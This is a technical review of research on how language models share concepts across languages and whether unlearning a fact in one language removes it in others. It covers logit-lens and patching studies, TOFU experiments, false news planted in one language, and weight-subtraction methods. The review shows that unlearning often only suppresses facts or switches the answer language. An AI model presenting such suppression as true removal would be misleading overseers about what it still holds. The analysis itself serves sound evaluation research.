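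English had an advantage in Claude, mostly in producing output. The features for largeness promoted the English word directly, while the French and Chinese words depended more on additional language-specific features. Similarly, Qian and Scherrer could switch the output to English just by adding one direction to the hidden state, the same one for every sentence. English thus looks like a default that the model overrides when another language is required. If so, both camps may be partly right. The middle layers would hold concepts that the languages share, and the logit lens would show English words because English is the default way of expressing them.

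Two papers from 2026 make it harder to classify the shared concept space as either neutral or English. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) patched activations in Aya Expanse and Llama 3 and found that English had an unusually small influence on the output, both as the language copied from and as the language copied into. It suggests that English may be the form in which these models represent meaning most neutrally, so "neutral" and "English" would describe nearly the same thing. *Double Trouble* (2026) found that training on a second language shifted where English concepts lay relative to one another. It compared 40 models, some trained on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages. The shared space is therefore shaped by all the languages in the training mixture, of which English is only the largest.

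The dispute matters less for unlearning, because a change to the common representation could reach several languages whether or not that representation leans towards English. A lean towards English would mainly make English the better language to unlearn in, as in the adjusted linear model.

### Model size and training data

Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The researchers took paragraphs and their translations, counted the features active on both versions, and divided by the number active on either. The difference between the models was greatest for pairs of languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. However, the comparison covers only two models, and results elsewhere are mixed.

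*Qwen-Scope* (2026) found that features that respond to toxic text overlap somewhat more between languages in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B, and overlap most in the middle layers of both. But *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects, found no consistent relation between model size and similarity across languages. Similarity rose with size in some model families and levelled off in others. Two languages that a model handled equally well did not necessarily have similar circuits. Larger models may tend to share more between languages, but not reliably enough to predict how a large model will forget from how a small one does. All the models in these studies are also smaller or older than the leading systems of late 2026.

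The role of translated text in training is also unclear. Körner and colleagues saw translation improve in the last tenth of EuroLLM's training, especially for languages with less data. They credit the texts available in several languages that its developers added then. But the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34% in that phase, so the cause is uncertain. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) tested the effect of translated text separately by training Finnish–English models with different amounts of it. All of them developed shared representations, even the one trained without translated text. The share of neurons that responded to both languages peaked at close to 60%, in layers 14 and 15, and the amount of translated text made no significant difference.

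### From word meanings to facts

These experiments mostly used common nouns. Dumas and colleagues drew theirs from a list of 200 words that are easy to picture, and did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Even among ordinary nouns, Körner and colleagues found that patching produced more errors for infrequent words, some of which the model almost never translated correctly. This is a concern for unlearning, which often targets people who seldom appear in the training text.

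Qian and Scherrer extended their patching from single words to reading-comprehension questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while states from unrelated questions left it near the 25% expected by chance. But the test was multiple choice, and the correct option had the same letter in both languages. A hidden state that carried only "B" would have raised accuracy just as much, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the passage in a shared form.

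Translation experiments also test word meanings rather than facts. They support the linear model's split of a hidden state into meaning and language, but they do not test whether a single matrix entry links a question about Carmen Montenegro to historical fiction. A translation prompt already contains the concept, and the language model only has to express it in another language. To name Montenegro's genre, the model has to retrieve a link from its weights. It could represent "historical fiction" identically in English and Korean and still have learned that link twice, once from English text and once from Korean. Schut and colleagues found that similar layers mattered for recalling capital cities in different languages, but one layer can hold a separate entry for each language.

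Unlearning has to break this link without damaging the concepts it connects. If unlearning removed Montenegro's genre by erasing the concept of historical fiction, the model would also fail on every other historical novelist in the retain set, in every language that shares the concept.

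## Facts a model gives in one language but not in another

Llama 2 7B answers Ottawa when asked in English for the capital of Canada, but Toronto when asked in Chinese. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages and found that they often fail to give in one language facts that they give correctly in another.

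The wrong answer in Chinese has at least three possible explanations. The model may store the fact in a form it could retrieve from any language, but fail to retrieve it when asked in Chinese. It may retrieve the fact but fail to express it in Chinese. Or it may have learned the fact in a form it can retrieve only when asked in English. In each case the fact is still in the weights, so a wrong answer does not prove that the model has forgotten it.

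### Right in the middle layers, wrong at the end

*Lost in Multilinguality* looks for the layer at which a model goes wrong when it fails to give a fact in one language that it gives in another. Its dataset, KLAR, has 2,619 facts in 17 languages and covers 20 relations, such as capital, religion and native language. Every prompt ends with "The answer is:", so the model should give the answer next. The researchers tested Llama 2 7B in 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M, a small model whose training text was only 31% English, in seven. Of the facts that Llama 2 gave correctly in English or Spanish, it gave 89% correctly in both. For English and Chinese, the figure was 62%.

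The researchers used the logit lens to rank the correct answer among all tokens in the vocabulary, both in the question's language and in English. In Llama 2, both answers began to rise in rank at about layer 12. At layer 28, the English answer began to fall while the answer in the question's language kept rising. In BLOOM, which has 24 layers, both rose together from layer 15 to layer 19.

Comparing hidden states gave the same boundaries. At the last token, the states for the same fact in two languages reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the middle layers (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). States for facts with different relations began to diverge at about layer 9. States for the capitals of two different countries began to diverge only at layer 12 in Llama 2. The model therefore seems to determine the type of answer first, then the answer itself, and then the word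 for it.

When the models answered wrongly, the correct answer's average rank still rose through the middle layers, and the wrong answer overtook it only near the final layers. For a Chinese question about the capital of West Germany, the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured "Bonn" in English, but the model answered "Berlin" in Chinese. The researchers conclude that the models fail mainly at the late step of converting the answer into the target language. However, they report average ranks and individual examples, not the share of errors that follow this pattern, so many of the errors may not follow it.

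### How many errors arise late

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that one model, Llama 3.2 3B, made on questions about 477 facts in six languages. The model answered 21.3% of the questions correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer ranked first around layer 21, but the model then failed to translate it into the language of the question. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never ranked first.

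The two results do not necessarily contradict each other, because the studies selected different errors. *Lost in Multilinguality* analysed facts the model gave correctly in English. Lu and colleagues appear to have counted every wrong answer, including those about facts the model may not know in any language, so their 21.7% is probably too low for facts the model does know.

Both groups tried to repair the errors. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, a linear function replaces the last layers:

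f(h) = Wh + b

Here h is the hidden state at layer 30 in Llama 2 or layer 21 in BLOOM, and f(h) approximates the final hidden state. The researchers fitted W and b separately for each language, using 25 correctly answered facts per relation. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Agreement between languages rose by five to six percentage points in both models.

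The gain is real, but it only weakly supports the diagnosis. English also improved, and in BLOOM it improved the most, by 11.4 points. If the shortcut worked by repairing a faulty step out of a shared space that leans towards English and other European languages, English should not have gained the most. The shortcut also starts two layers after the model begins switching languages, and the researchers chose its settings to maximise accuracy on the same dataset used for the final scores. The shortcut may simply be a better way to read out answers in general.

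The repairs by Lu and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure more clearly. They computed the average difference between the model's hidden states when it translates a word and when it recalls a fact, then added this difference at layer 21 during fact recall. With this change, the model turned 68% of its correct intermediate answers into the correct final word, up from 40%.

For answers that never appeared in the middle layers, the researchers averaged hidden states from prompts containing five worked examples and added that average at layer 3. More correct English answers then appeared in the middle layers. The added vector was the same for all ten relations and all languages, so it could hardly have contained the individual answers, and at least some of the missing facts must have been in the weights. Part of the gain may have come from the worked examples showing what sort of answer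 to give. With both repairs, accuracy rose by 19 points on average and by up to 37.6 points in the weakest language.

### Models that work in the language of the question

Both studies assume that the model passes through a shared stage. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found that larger models may do so less. They tested three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice questions and used the logit lens to compare the probability of the answer options in the question's language with that of their English translations. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, the English options were more probable. In Gemma 2 27B, the options in the question's language were more probable from layer 22 onwards, and the larger Qwen models tended the same way.

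The more a model leaned towards a given language, the less accurate it tended to be in that language and the less its correct answers overlapped with those in other languages. On questions about world knowledge, the correlation between this lean and the overlap was −0.7 in the smallest Qwen model and −0.5 in the largest, where it was no longer statistically significant. On reading comprehension, it went from −0.5 in the smallest model to zero in the largest. On a commonsense test, it stayed near −0.9 at every size, though that test covered only ten languages. Lim and colleagues suggest that larger models are less affected because they have room to store knowledge in several languages independently.

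Their measure of transfer cannot confirm this. It is the share of questions answered correctly in one language that the model also answers correctly in another, so it counts a fact learned separately in each language the same as a fact learned once and shared. The correlations also do not show whether leaning towards a language causes the errors or only accompanies poor knowledge of that language. To test this, they steered hidden states towards those for English. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised both accuracy and agreement with English, and steering the opposite way lowered both. Larger models gained less, and in Qwen 2.5 32B agreement sometimes rose while accuracy fell.

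The trend with size is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that its larger model shared more features between languages. The methods measure different things, since a hidden state can contain a shared meaning and already point towards Korean words. But Lim and colleagues also found that hidden states clustered by language more tightly in Gemma 2 27B than in the 9B model, so the difference in method probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

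### Facts learned once per language

An English "Ottawa" in the middle of a Chinese question shows that the two languages share a representation of the answer, but they may not share the link from Canada to Ottawa.

A model may represent a question similarly in two languages without drawing on a shared store of facts to answer it. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that were each trained on a single language. A rotation can align their representations of parallel sentences, and the same rotation can transfer factual content from one model to another. The models share no weights, so they cannot share a store of facts. The comparison is limited because hidden states within one multilingual model match across languages without any rotation.

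Controlling what a model reads gives more direct evidence. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained tiny transformers, with about two million parameters, on facts about where and when invented people were born and died. They wrote the facts in two artificial languages that shared names, cities and years but no other words. The models recalled over 99% of the facts in the language in which they had learned them. In the other language, recall ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training data.

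Recall across languages was high only when a model represented the same fact similarly in both languages. Whether it did so was settled early in training. Models were more likely to represent facts separately when the languages were easy to tell apart and when knowing the language helped predict the answer, as it would if Spanish texts mentioned Spanish cities more often. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities, so a single model can share some kinds of fact between languages and keep others separate.

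Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, moved to natural languages and larger models. They mixed 2,048 invented facts into the pretraining text, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. They then fitted the equation

accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

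where N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures in languages A and B. The ratio β_B/β_A is the value of reading a fact in B, relative to reading it in A, when the question comes in A. If the languages shared the fact fully, it would be 100%.

| Languages | Model size | Value of an exposure in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million parameters | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion parameters | 5.9% |
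| English and Russian | 360 million parameters | 1.9% |
| English and a copy of English with its own tokens | 360 million parameters | −2.6% |
| English and a copy of English with its own tokens | 7 billion parameters | −1.5% |

By the first row's figure, a thousand readings in Arabic help the model answer an English question about as much as nine readings in English. The negative values are noise around zero. The copied English differs from the original only in its tokens, so grammar and culture cannot explain its result. When matching tokens shared half of their initial vector, the value rose to 82.7%. Replacing Arabic words one by one with English ones, while keeping the Arabic word order, raised the English–Arabic figure in the small model from 0.9% to 12.6%.

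Gaber and colleagues infer that a model trained on a fact in two languages stores it twice. That goes a little beyond their evidence, which is answers to multiple-choice questions. The scores would be the same if the model stored the fact once but could not recall it when asked in English. Gaber and colleagues cite work by Calderon and colleagues in which recall, rather than storage, was the bottleneck. In the copied-English model, matching tokens also had unrelated vectors, so the model may never have learned that two strings named the same company. Commercial models train on far more text and may learn more of these connections.

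For real facts, the evidence is observational. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked recall of 1,197 KLAR facts in 12 languages during the training of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They estimated a fact's frequency by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its answer. By the last checkpoint, the correlation between the logarithm of this frequency and the probability of correct recall was 0.93. This fits the view that models learn a fact separately in each language, because if reading it in English were enough for every language, its frequency in Korean should matter little. But well-known facts tend to be frequent in every language, so the correlation is only suggestive.

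In each language other than English, Liu and colleagues also found between 134 and 384 facts that the model recalled despite their low frequency. They attribute most of these to transfer from English. This is supported by the hidden states for the recalled facts, which were closer to the English ones than the hidden states for rare facts the model got wrong. But many of the recalled facts involved relations such as continent and religion, which have few possible answers, so a guess is often correct. In pretraining, the model probably learns some facts in a form shared across languages and many others at least partly separately in each language.

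### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a model gives a fact in English and fails in Korean. The following observations would help to identify the reason.

| Observation | Korean question fails to retrieve the fact | Model retrieves the fact but fails to express it | Fact is tied to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the middle layers for the Korean question | No | Yes | No |
| Korean question with an English answer | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
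| General help with recall, such as examples about other facts | Can restore the answer | Unnecessary for retrieval | Does not restore it |
| English question with its English-specific part removed | Still retrieves the fact | Still retrieves the fact | No longer retrieves it |

The test in the last row is the most useful for distinguishing a failure to retrieve a fact from a fact tied to English. It is similar to the earlier test in the linear model, but that test removed the shared part of the question instead. In a real model, the test requires cleanly separating language from meaning, which is hard. A negative result in the first row is weak evidence because the logit lens only detects answers that already resemble words.

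### Wrong answers after unlearning

If developers unlearn a fact in English and the model then also gets it wrong in Korean, the Korean error is evidence that the forgetting transferred only if the model could answer in Korean before the unlearning. A test in a held-out language therefore needs scores from both before and after unlearning.

A model that answers a question correctly before unlearning and wrongly afterwards may still hold the fact. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, on a model that had not undergone unlearning, the correct answer had appeared in English in the intermediate layers in about a fifth of the wrong answers. An unlearning method that weakened retrieval from Korean questions, or the later conversion of the answer into Korean, would produce the same errors, and a general intervention like the one they used might recover the fact. A wrong answer in English, the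 language used for unlearning, does not show that the fact is gone either. Checking the middle layers for the answer as well takes little extra work.

If a model learned a fact separately from English and Korean text, an update that removes the English version could leave the Korean one usable. Developers would then need forget examples in every language in which the model learned the fact, but for real facts they seldom know which languages those are. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by using invented facts, but they usually teach them by fine-tuning a model that already has a shared concept space. Forgetting may therefore transfer between languages more easily in these experiments than it would for facts learned in pretraining.

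## Unlearning in one language and testing in others

Early results suggested that forgetting in English hardly carries over to other languages. *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Choi, Min and Choo, 2024) unlearned English sentences from BLOOM and found that the model predicted the words of their translations almost as well as before. But this experiment could hardly have measured the loss of a fact, because the sentences came from a translation benchmark and BLOOM seems to have had no particular memory of them. Before any unlearning, the 3-billion-parameter version of BLOOM predicted 35.8% of the tokens correctly in the English forget set and 36.6% in the English test sentences. Later studies first teach the model something it could not otherwise know.

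### Invented authors in ten languages

*Multilingual Amnesia* covers the most language pairs. The researchers translated TOFU into nine languages and fine-tuned Aya Expanse 8B on the English original and all nine translations. They then unlearned two of the 200 authors in one language and tested the model in all ten, repeating this for each language in turn.

They compared three objectives. Gradient difference minimises

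−CE(forget set) + CE(retain set)

where CE, the cross-entropy, is high when the model gives the correct answers a low probability. This combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. A variant adds a penalty, known as a KL term, when the model's predictions drift away from its original ones. The remaining objective is NPO.

Their main measure is the probability of the correct answer, averaged per token:

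P(answer | question)^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. The table gives this probability for the two authors after unlearning in English. The reference model never learned about them.

| Test language | Before unlearning | Reference model | Gradient difference | With KL term | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
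| Korean | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

With the first two objectives, most of the forgetting carried over to French, which is close to English. The model kept most of its score in Hindi, which is more distant. Korean doesn't fit this pattern, because it is unrelated to English but its score fell almost as much as the French score.

In the other direction, unlearning in French lowered the English probability to 0.32, 0.12 and 0.71, so the effect between the two languages is nearly symmetric. The researchers suggest that French may affect English more than the reverse, using questions about the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti as an example. After unlearning in English, the model made up an award for him when asked in English, but still correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. After unlearning in French, it got both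 answers wrong. The averages don't show this difference, however. The researchers also report an asymmetry between English and Russian, which appears clearly with only one of the three objectives.

The researchers conclude that unlearning mostly stays in the language in which it takes place. This held for NPO, where unlearning in English lowered the average over the other nine languages only from 0.93 to 0.79. With gradient difference, that average fell to 0.51, and even unlearning in Hindi, which affected the other languages least, lowered their average to 0.71. Both drops are larger than the "minimal spillover" the researchers describe. General damage does not fully explain them, because after gradient difference in English, the French probability for the retained authors fell only from 0.97 to 0.87.

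It is hard to tell from these averages how many facts the model lost. Take a 20-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.96. If the one token that carries the fact drops to 0.001 and the other 19 stay the same, the average is still 0.68, which is the French score after NPO. The model could also get that score by becoming a little less sure of every token.

The researchers also report TOFU's ratio of the probability of wrong answers to that of a reworded right answer, which should rise as the model loses the fact. In English, it was 0.48 before unlearning and 0.67 in the reference model. Gradient difference in English raised it only to 0.51, although the probability of the original answer dropped to zero. The model had stopped producing the wording it learned in training, but the right answer was still almost as probable relative to wrong ones as before. In French, the ratio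 rose from 0.48 to 0.53. By this measure, the model forgot little in either language, which suggests that unlearning only suppressed the facts, even in English.

### Stereotypes

The same researchers also tried to make a model unlearn stereotypes, and here the effect spread across languages. They turned SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes about people from 178 countries, into multiple-choice questions, such as where a "wealthy" person comes from. One option matches the stereotype and another is "Unknown". They penalised the stereotyped answer and rewarded "Unknown". After training in English, the model gave far fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages tested, and NPO produced similar results.

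The experiments on stereotypes and invented facts differ in too many other ways to show that the model stores stereotypes in the shared concept space and invented facts separately by language. The model learned the stereotypes in pretraining and the facts in fine-tuning. The researchers scored the stereotypes by which option the model chose and the facts by the probability of a whole sentence.

More importantly, the stereotype training taught the model a new answer, "Unknown", that suits every question in the test, and a model can learn to choose it without losing any stereotypes. The researchers had to add a penalty for changes on general questions, because without it the model began to give neutral answers to unrelated questions too. This looks like a general tendency to answer neutrally, which could well transfer between languages more easily than the loss of 40 particular answers. The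 model was also more biased in some languages than in others before training, which makes it hard to compare the size of the transfer.

### False news planted in one language

In the TOFU experiment, the model learned each fact in ten languages, so it may have stored a separate copy for each language. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs*, planted false information in one language at a time. They added a false claim to each of 100 news stories, for example that artworks in a museum's AI exhibition contained subliminal messages, and had GPT-4o write 20 articles around each claim. They trained nine versions of Llama 3 8B, each on genuine English articles plus the false articles in a single language. The false claims spread to answers in other languages, though the models repeated them most when asked in the language of the false articles.

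Lu and Koehn did the unlearning by combining gradient ascent on newly written false articles with ordinary training on genuine ones. GPT-4 judged whether the model's answers contained the false claim. When both the false articles and the unlearning were in English, false answers fell by 94% across question languages. The table covers the models trained on the false articles in another language. "High-resource" languages (German, French, Russian and Chinese) have a lot of training text, and "low-resource" ones (Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian) have little.

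| Unlearning language | English questions | Questions in the language of the false articles | Other high-resource languages | Other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Smaller fall, with some increases |
| Language of the false articles | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| Half of each | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone |

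The second row is surprising. In the linear model, unlearning a fact in the language it was learned in removes it from every language, and Skow and colleagues found something close to that.

The languages in which the models replied may explain part of the pattern. Before unlearning, 62% of the replies to high-resource questions about the false claims were at least partly in English. Replies to low-resource questions often included the language of the false articles. Unlearning in English could therefore reduce false answers to German questions just by blocking English output. Unlearning in Hausa could do the same for Armenian questions that the model tended to answer in Hausa. In the linear model, blocking a language in this way is a change near the output that leaves the stored fact intact. Unlearning in both languages would then work because it blocks output in both of the languages the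 models usually used for these replies.

Lu and Koehn instead infer from this pattern that models answer high-resource questions from knowledge that has transferred between languages, and low-resource questions from knowledge tied to the original language. Their counts fit either explanation, because the models' reply language was not fixed.

False answers rose by 30% for English questions and by 117% for questions in low-resource languages after unlearning in 20 further languages at once. Whatever its cause, the increase shows that the false information was still in the weights.

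### Right answers in the wrong language

Hwang, Kim and colleagues show more directly in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) that a model can keep an answer's content but change its language. They invented 40 people with seven attributes each, such as birthday, religion and hobby. They taught Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B these facts in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean until both models knew them almost perfectly, then had the models unlearn some of the people in English only.

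When the researchers scored Qwen2 by exact match with the correct answer, it got nothing right on the forget set in four of the five languages. This doesn't show that forgetting transferred completely, because Qwen2 now answered nearly every question in Chinese and so also got almost nothing right on the retain set in those languages. They then had ChatGPT judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, whatever its language.

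| Question language | Forget set, exact match | Forget set, judged by meaning | Retain set, judged by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

All scores on the forget set are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that it had only 14 questions, seven about each of two people. Random guessing would get nearly three of them right, since gender had two possible values in the dataset, and religion and education had three each. The nine right answers in Korean are well beyond luck, but the five in Russian may not be. The retain set is much larger, so it is more reliable evidence of the failure of exact matching.

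Hwang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent on English text lowers the probability of English words, and that a model with closely aligned languages can do this by switching to equivalent words in another language. Two checks support this, since the switching almost disappeared both when they unlearned in all five languages and when they had taught Qwen2 the facts only in English. Llama 2, which is more centred on English, hardly switched.

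In Llama 3.1 8B, the switch was more selective. The model answered English questions almost entirely in Spanish but mostly answered German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai questions in the language of the question. Judged by meaning, it still answered 57% of the English forget questions correctly. It could therefore still retrieve many of the facts from an English question, but it gave the answer in a different language. The linear model predicts this for a change near the output, though the researchers did not check which layers had changed. They report that Chinese in Qwen2 and Spanish in Llama 3.1 were the languages most similar to English, but they measured this only at the first layer, which is weak evidence about the shared concept space.

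The same scoring problem may affect *Multilingual Amnesia*, which measures the probability of an answer in the question's language. A model that would give the right answer, but in another language, would get a low score. After unlearning in Indonesian with gradient difference, the model tended to reply in English, so some of what looks like forgetting may be a switch of language. Lu and Koehn's judge looked for the false claim rather than a fixed wording, so this error is less likely to affect their counts.

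### Training data or closeness of languages

Lu and Koehn link how forgetting spreads across languages with how much training text each language has. *Multilingual Amnesia* argues that the amount of text does not fully explain the spread, and finds that syntactic similarity is the best predictor among the distances it tested. Neither study can support a strong version of its claim.

Lu and Koehn compared two groups of four languages. The groups differ in training text, but also in how well the model understands questions and which language it tends to reply in. Their test of related languages is evidence that closeness alone does not explain whether unlearning carries over from one language to another. Unlearning in Dutch removed 27 false answers to German questions, but unlearning in Hindi removed only three false answers to Urdu questions. Hindi and Urdu share most of their grammar but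 not their script, so script may matter more here than grammar.

The evidence for syntax is a correlation across the 90 ordered pairs of languages in the TOFU experiment. The further apart two languages were in syntax, the more of the forgotten answer's probability remained. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.40, depending on the objective, so syntax accounts for at most 16% of the variation. The reported p-values are below 0.001, but they were calculated as if the pairs were independent, even though each language appears in 18 of them.

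The researchers did not calculate such a correlation for training data, but they ordered the languages by resource level and saw no clear pattern. All ten languages are in the upper half of the resource scale, so data quantity may still matter for a lower-resource language like Hausa.

Some individual pairs do suggest that similar syntax matters. Unlearning in Hindi affected Japanese, Korean and Farsi most with all three objectives. These languages normally put the verb last, as Hindi does, and only Farsi is related to Hindi. Belonging to the same family seems to matter less. With gradient difference, unlearning in English had the least effect on Hindi and Farsi, which are distantly related to English, and affected unrelated Indonesian almost as much as it affected French. But word order can't explain why unlearning in English also affected Korean so much.

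Syntax could also matter for a reason unrelated to where the model stores facts. The score is computed token by token over an answer, and languages with similar word order tend to mention the same things at similar points in a sentence. An update that disrupts an answer in one language may therefore disrupt the answer in a syntactically similar language in the same places.

The two explanations are compatible. In the linear model, more training data could shrink the language-specific part, and closeness between languages could increase their overlap. Either would increase transfer. Separating the two explanations would require training models on different amounts of the same language and comparing how forgetting spreads, which neither group did.

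### Weak transfer and separate storage

The English and French results add experimental evidence that weak transfer does not imply separate storage. All three objectives started from the same fine-tuned model, so the facts were in the same place each time. Yet after unlearning in English, the facts in French kept 14%, 25% or 71% of their original probability, depending on the objective. A researcher might therefore infer a separate French copy or a shared store, depending on whether they saw only the 71% result or only the 14% result.

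NPO also caused less forgetting in English, so part of the difference between the methods is probably due to how strongly each one unlearned. Gradient difference lowered the English score well below the reference model's, and the extra training may have had a larger effect on French. The inference still fails, because the transfer figure would then depend on how far the experimenter pushes the unlearning. Stopping every method at the same English score would make the comparison fairer but, as in the linear model, would not show whether there was one copy of the fact or two.

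The model may still have stored these facts separately, as Gaber and colleagues infer for facts learned in two languages during pretraining. Strong transfer would not prove shared storage either, as Qwen2's zero scores and Chinese answers show. To locate the knowledge, an experiment has to change one part of the representation, or one group of layers, and leave the rest unchanged.

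## Removing shared and language-specific directions from the weights

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Tyler Lizzo and Larry Heck tried to separate what languages share by subtracting chosen directions from a model's weights. They report that removing the directions common to all languages makes the model forget in every language, while removing the remaining directions specific to one language makes it forget only in that language. Either a shared store of facts or separate copies for each language could produce this result, and some of the published figures need checking.

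### Finding directions and subtracting them

In the linear model, deleting v sᵀ from the matrix W erased a fact because W no longer responded to the direction s. In a real model, s is unknown, so an experimenter has to estimate it. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2024) describes a method for doing this that selects directions within every layer, rather than selecting a layer.

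They begin by building a set of matrices for the "task", meaning the content that the model should lose. They replace all the model's weights with random numbers and train one layer at a time on examples of the task, moving on when the error on separate validation examples stops falling. Each trained matrix has the form

T = FG

where F has only 16 columns and G only 16 rows. T can therefore respond to at most 16 directions, out of the thousands available in a hidden state.

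The next step protects related tasks. The researchers train matrices for those tasks in the same way and break every matrix down into singular vectors, which are the directions it acts on. From each singular vector t of the unwanted task, they subtract its overlap with the singular vectors o₁, o₂, … of the related tasks:

t′ = t − Σ [(t · oⱼ) / (oⱼ · oⱼ)] oⱼ

If t is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), then t′ is (0, 4). Finally, they rebuild a matrix T′ from the trimmed vectors and subtract it from the original weights:

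W′ = W − T′

The case for this method is mainly that it gives good results, since it is not obvious why it should work. A network trained from random weights could perform the task along quite different directions from those in the original model, and subtracting that network's directions from the original would then do arbitrary damage.

The 2024 experiments removed whole skills from Llama 2 70B rather than single facts. Without the protective step, removing the ability to solve mathematical word problems lowered the word-problem score from 0.48 to 0.02, but it also lowered the plain arithmetic score from 0.99 to 0.63. With the protective step, the word-problem score fell to 0.09 and the arithmetic score only to 0.96. When arithmetic was the target, however, the arithmetic score fell only to 0.83 with the protective step. Lizzo and Heck suggest that the directions for arithmetic lie inside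 those for word problems, so protecting word problems left little to remove.

The same problem could arise with languages. If English and Korean shared nearly all of a fact's directions, protecting the Korean version would also protect the English one. So how far forgetting transfers depends partly on what the experimenter chooses to protect.

### What forget quality measures

For the multilingual experiments, the researchers translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and added Latin-letter versions of the Hindi and Chinese. The models had to forget 20 of the 200 invented authors.

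TOFU scores forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with a reference model that never learned about the 20 authors. Maini and colleagues base the comparison on the truth ratio, which is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right answer. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is the largest difference, over all values of r, between the two models' shares of questions with a truth ratio of r or less. Forget quality is the p-value for D, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value means that the test does not detect a difference between the models' truth ratios.

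*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* describes forget quality as a comparison with the original model instead. The researchers can't have calculated it that way, because a model compared with itself would get a p-value of 1, and their score for Llama 3 before unlearning is about 10⁻¹⁵ in English. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) contains the same mistake. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) gives the correct reference model, so the error probably affects only the earlier description.

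They also count a forget quality above 0.1 as success and attribute this threshold to TOFU, whereas Maini and colleagues use 0.05. Passing at either threshold does not prove that there is no difference, only that the test did not detect one. The test also considers only the truth ratio. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that most methods greatly improved forget quality, but the unlearned models still gave much lower probabilities to the answers a reference model would write.

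### After unlearning in English

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B after Lizzo and Heck applied their method in English. The last two columns show D in percentage points, calculated from the published p-values assuming 400 questions for each model.

| Test language | Utility before | Utility after | Forget quality after | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.257 | 29 | 7 |
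| Spanish | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.197 | 27 | 8 |
| Italian | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.249 | 31 | 7 |
| Hindi | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.0396 | 31 | 10 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.174 | 26 | 8 |

(The conversion is approximate. One test with 400 questions per model can return about 0.24 or 0.28 but nothing in between, so the published 0.257 may be an average over several runs.)

Only Hindi in its usual script, Devanagari, fails the test, and it does so narrowly. The pass mark of 0.1 corresponds to a D of about 9 points, and Hindi's D fell from 31 points to 10. Two sets of ratios from the same distribution would typically differ by about 6 points by chance, so by this measure most of the forgetting carried over.

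The larger problem in Hindi is that utility fell by 31%, compared with 3% in English, the language used for the unlearning. Some of the apparent forgetting in Hindi may therefore be part of a general decline. Utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which cover the retained authors, real authors and general facts. A single low score can pull this mean down sharply, so it does not show whether the model lost other facts or just became worse at Hindi.

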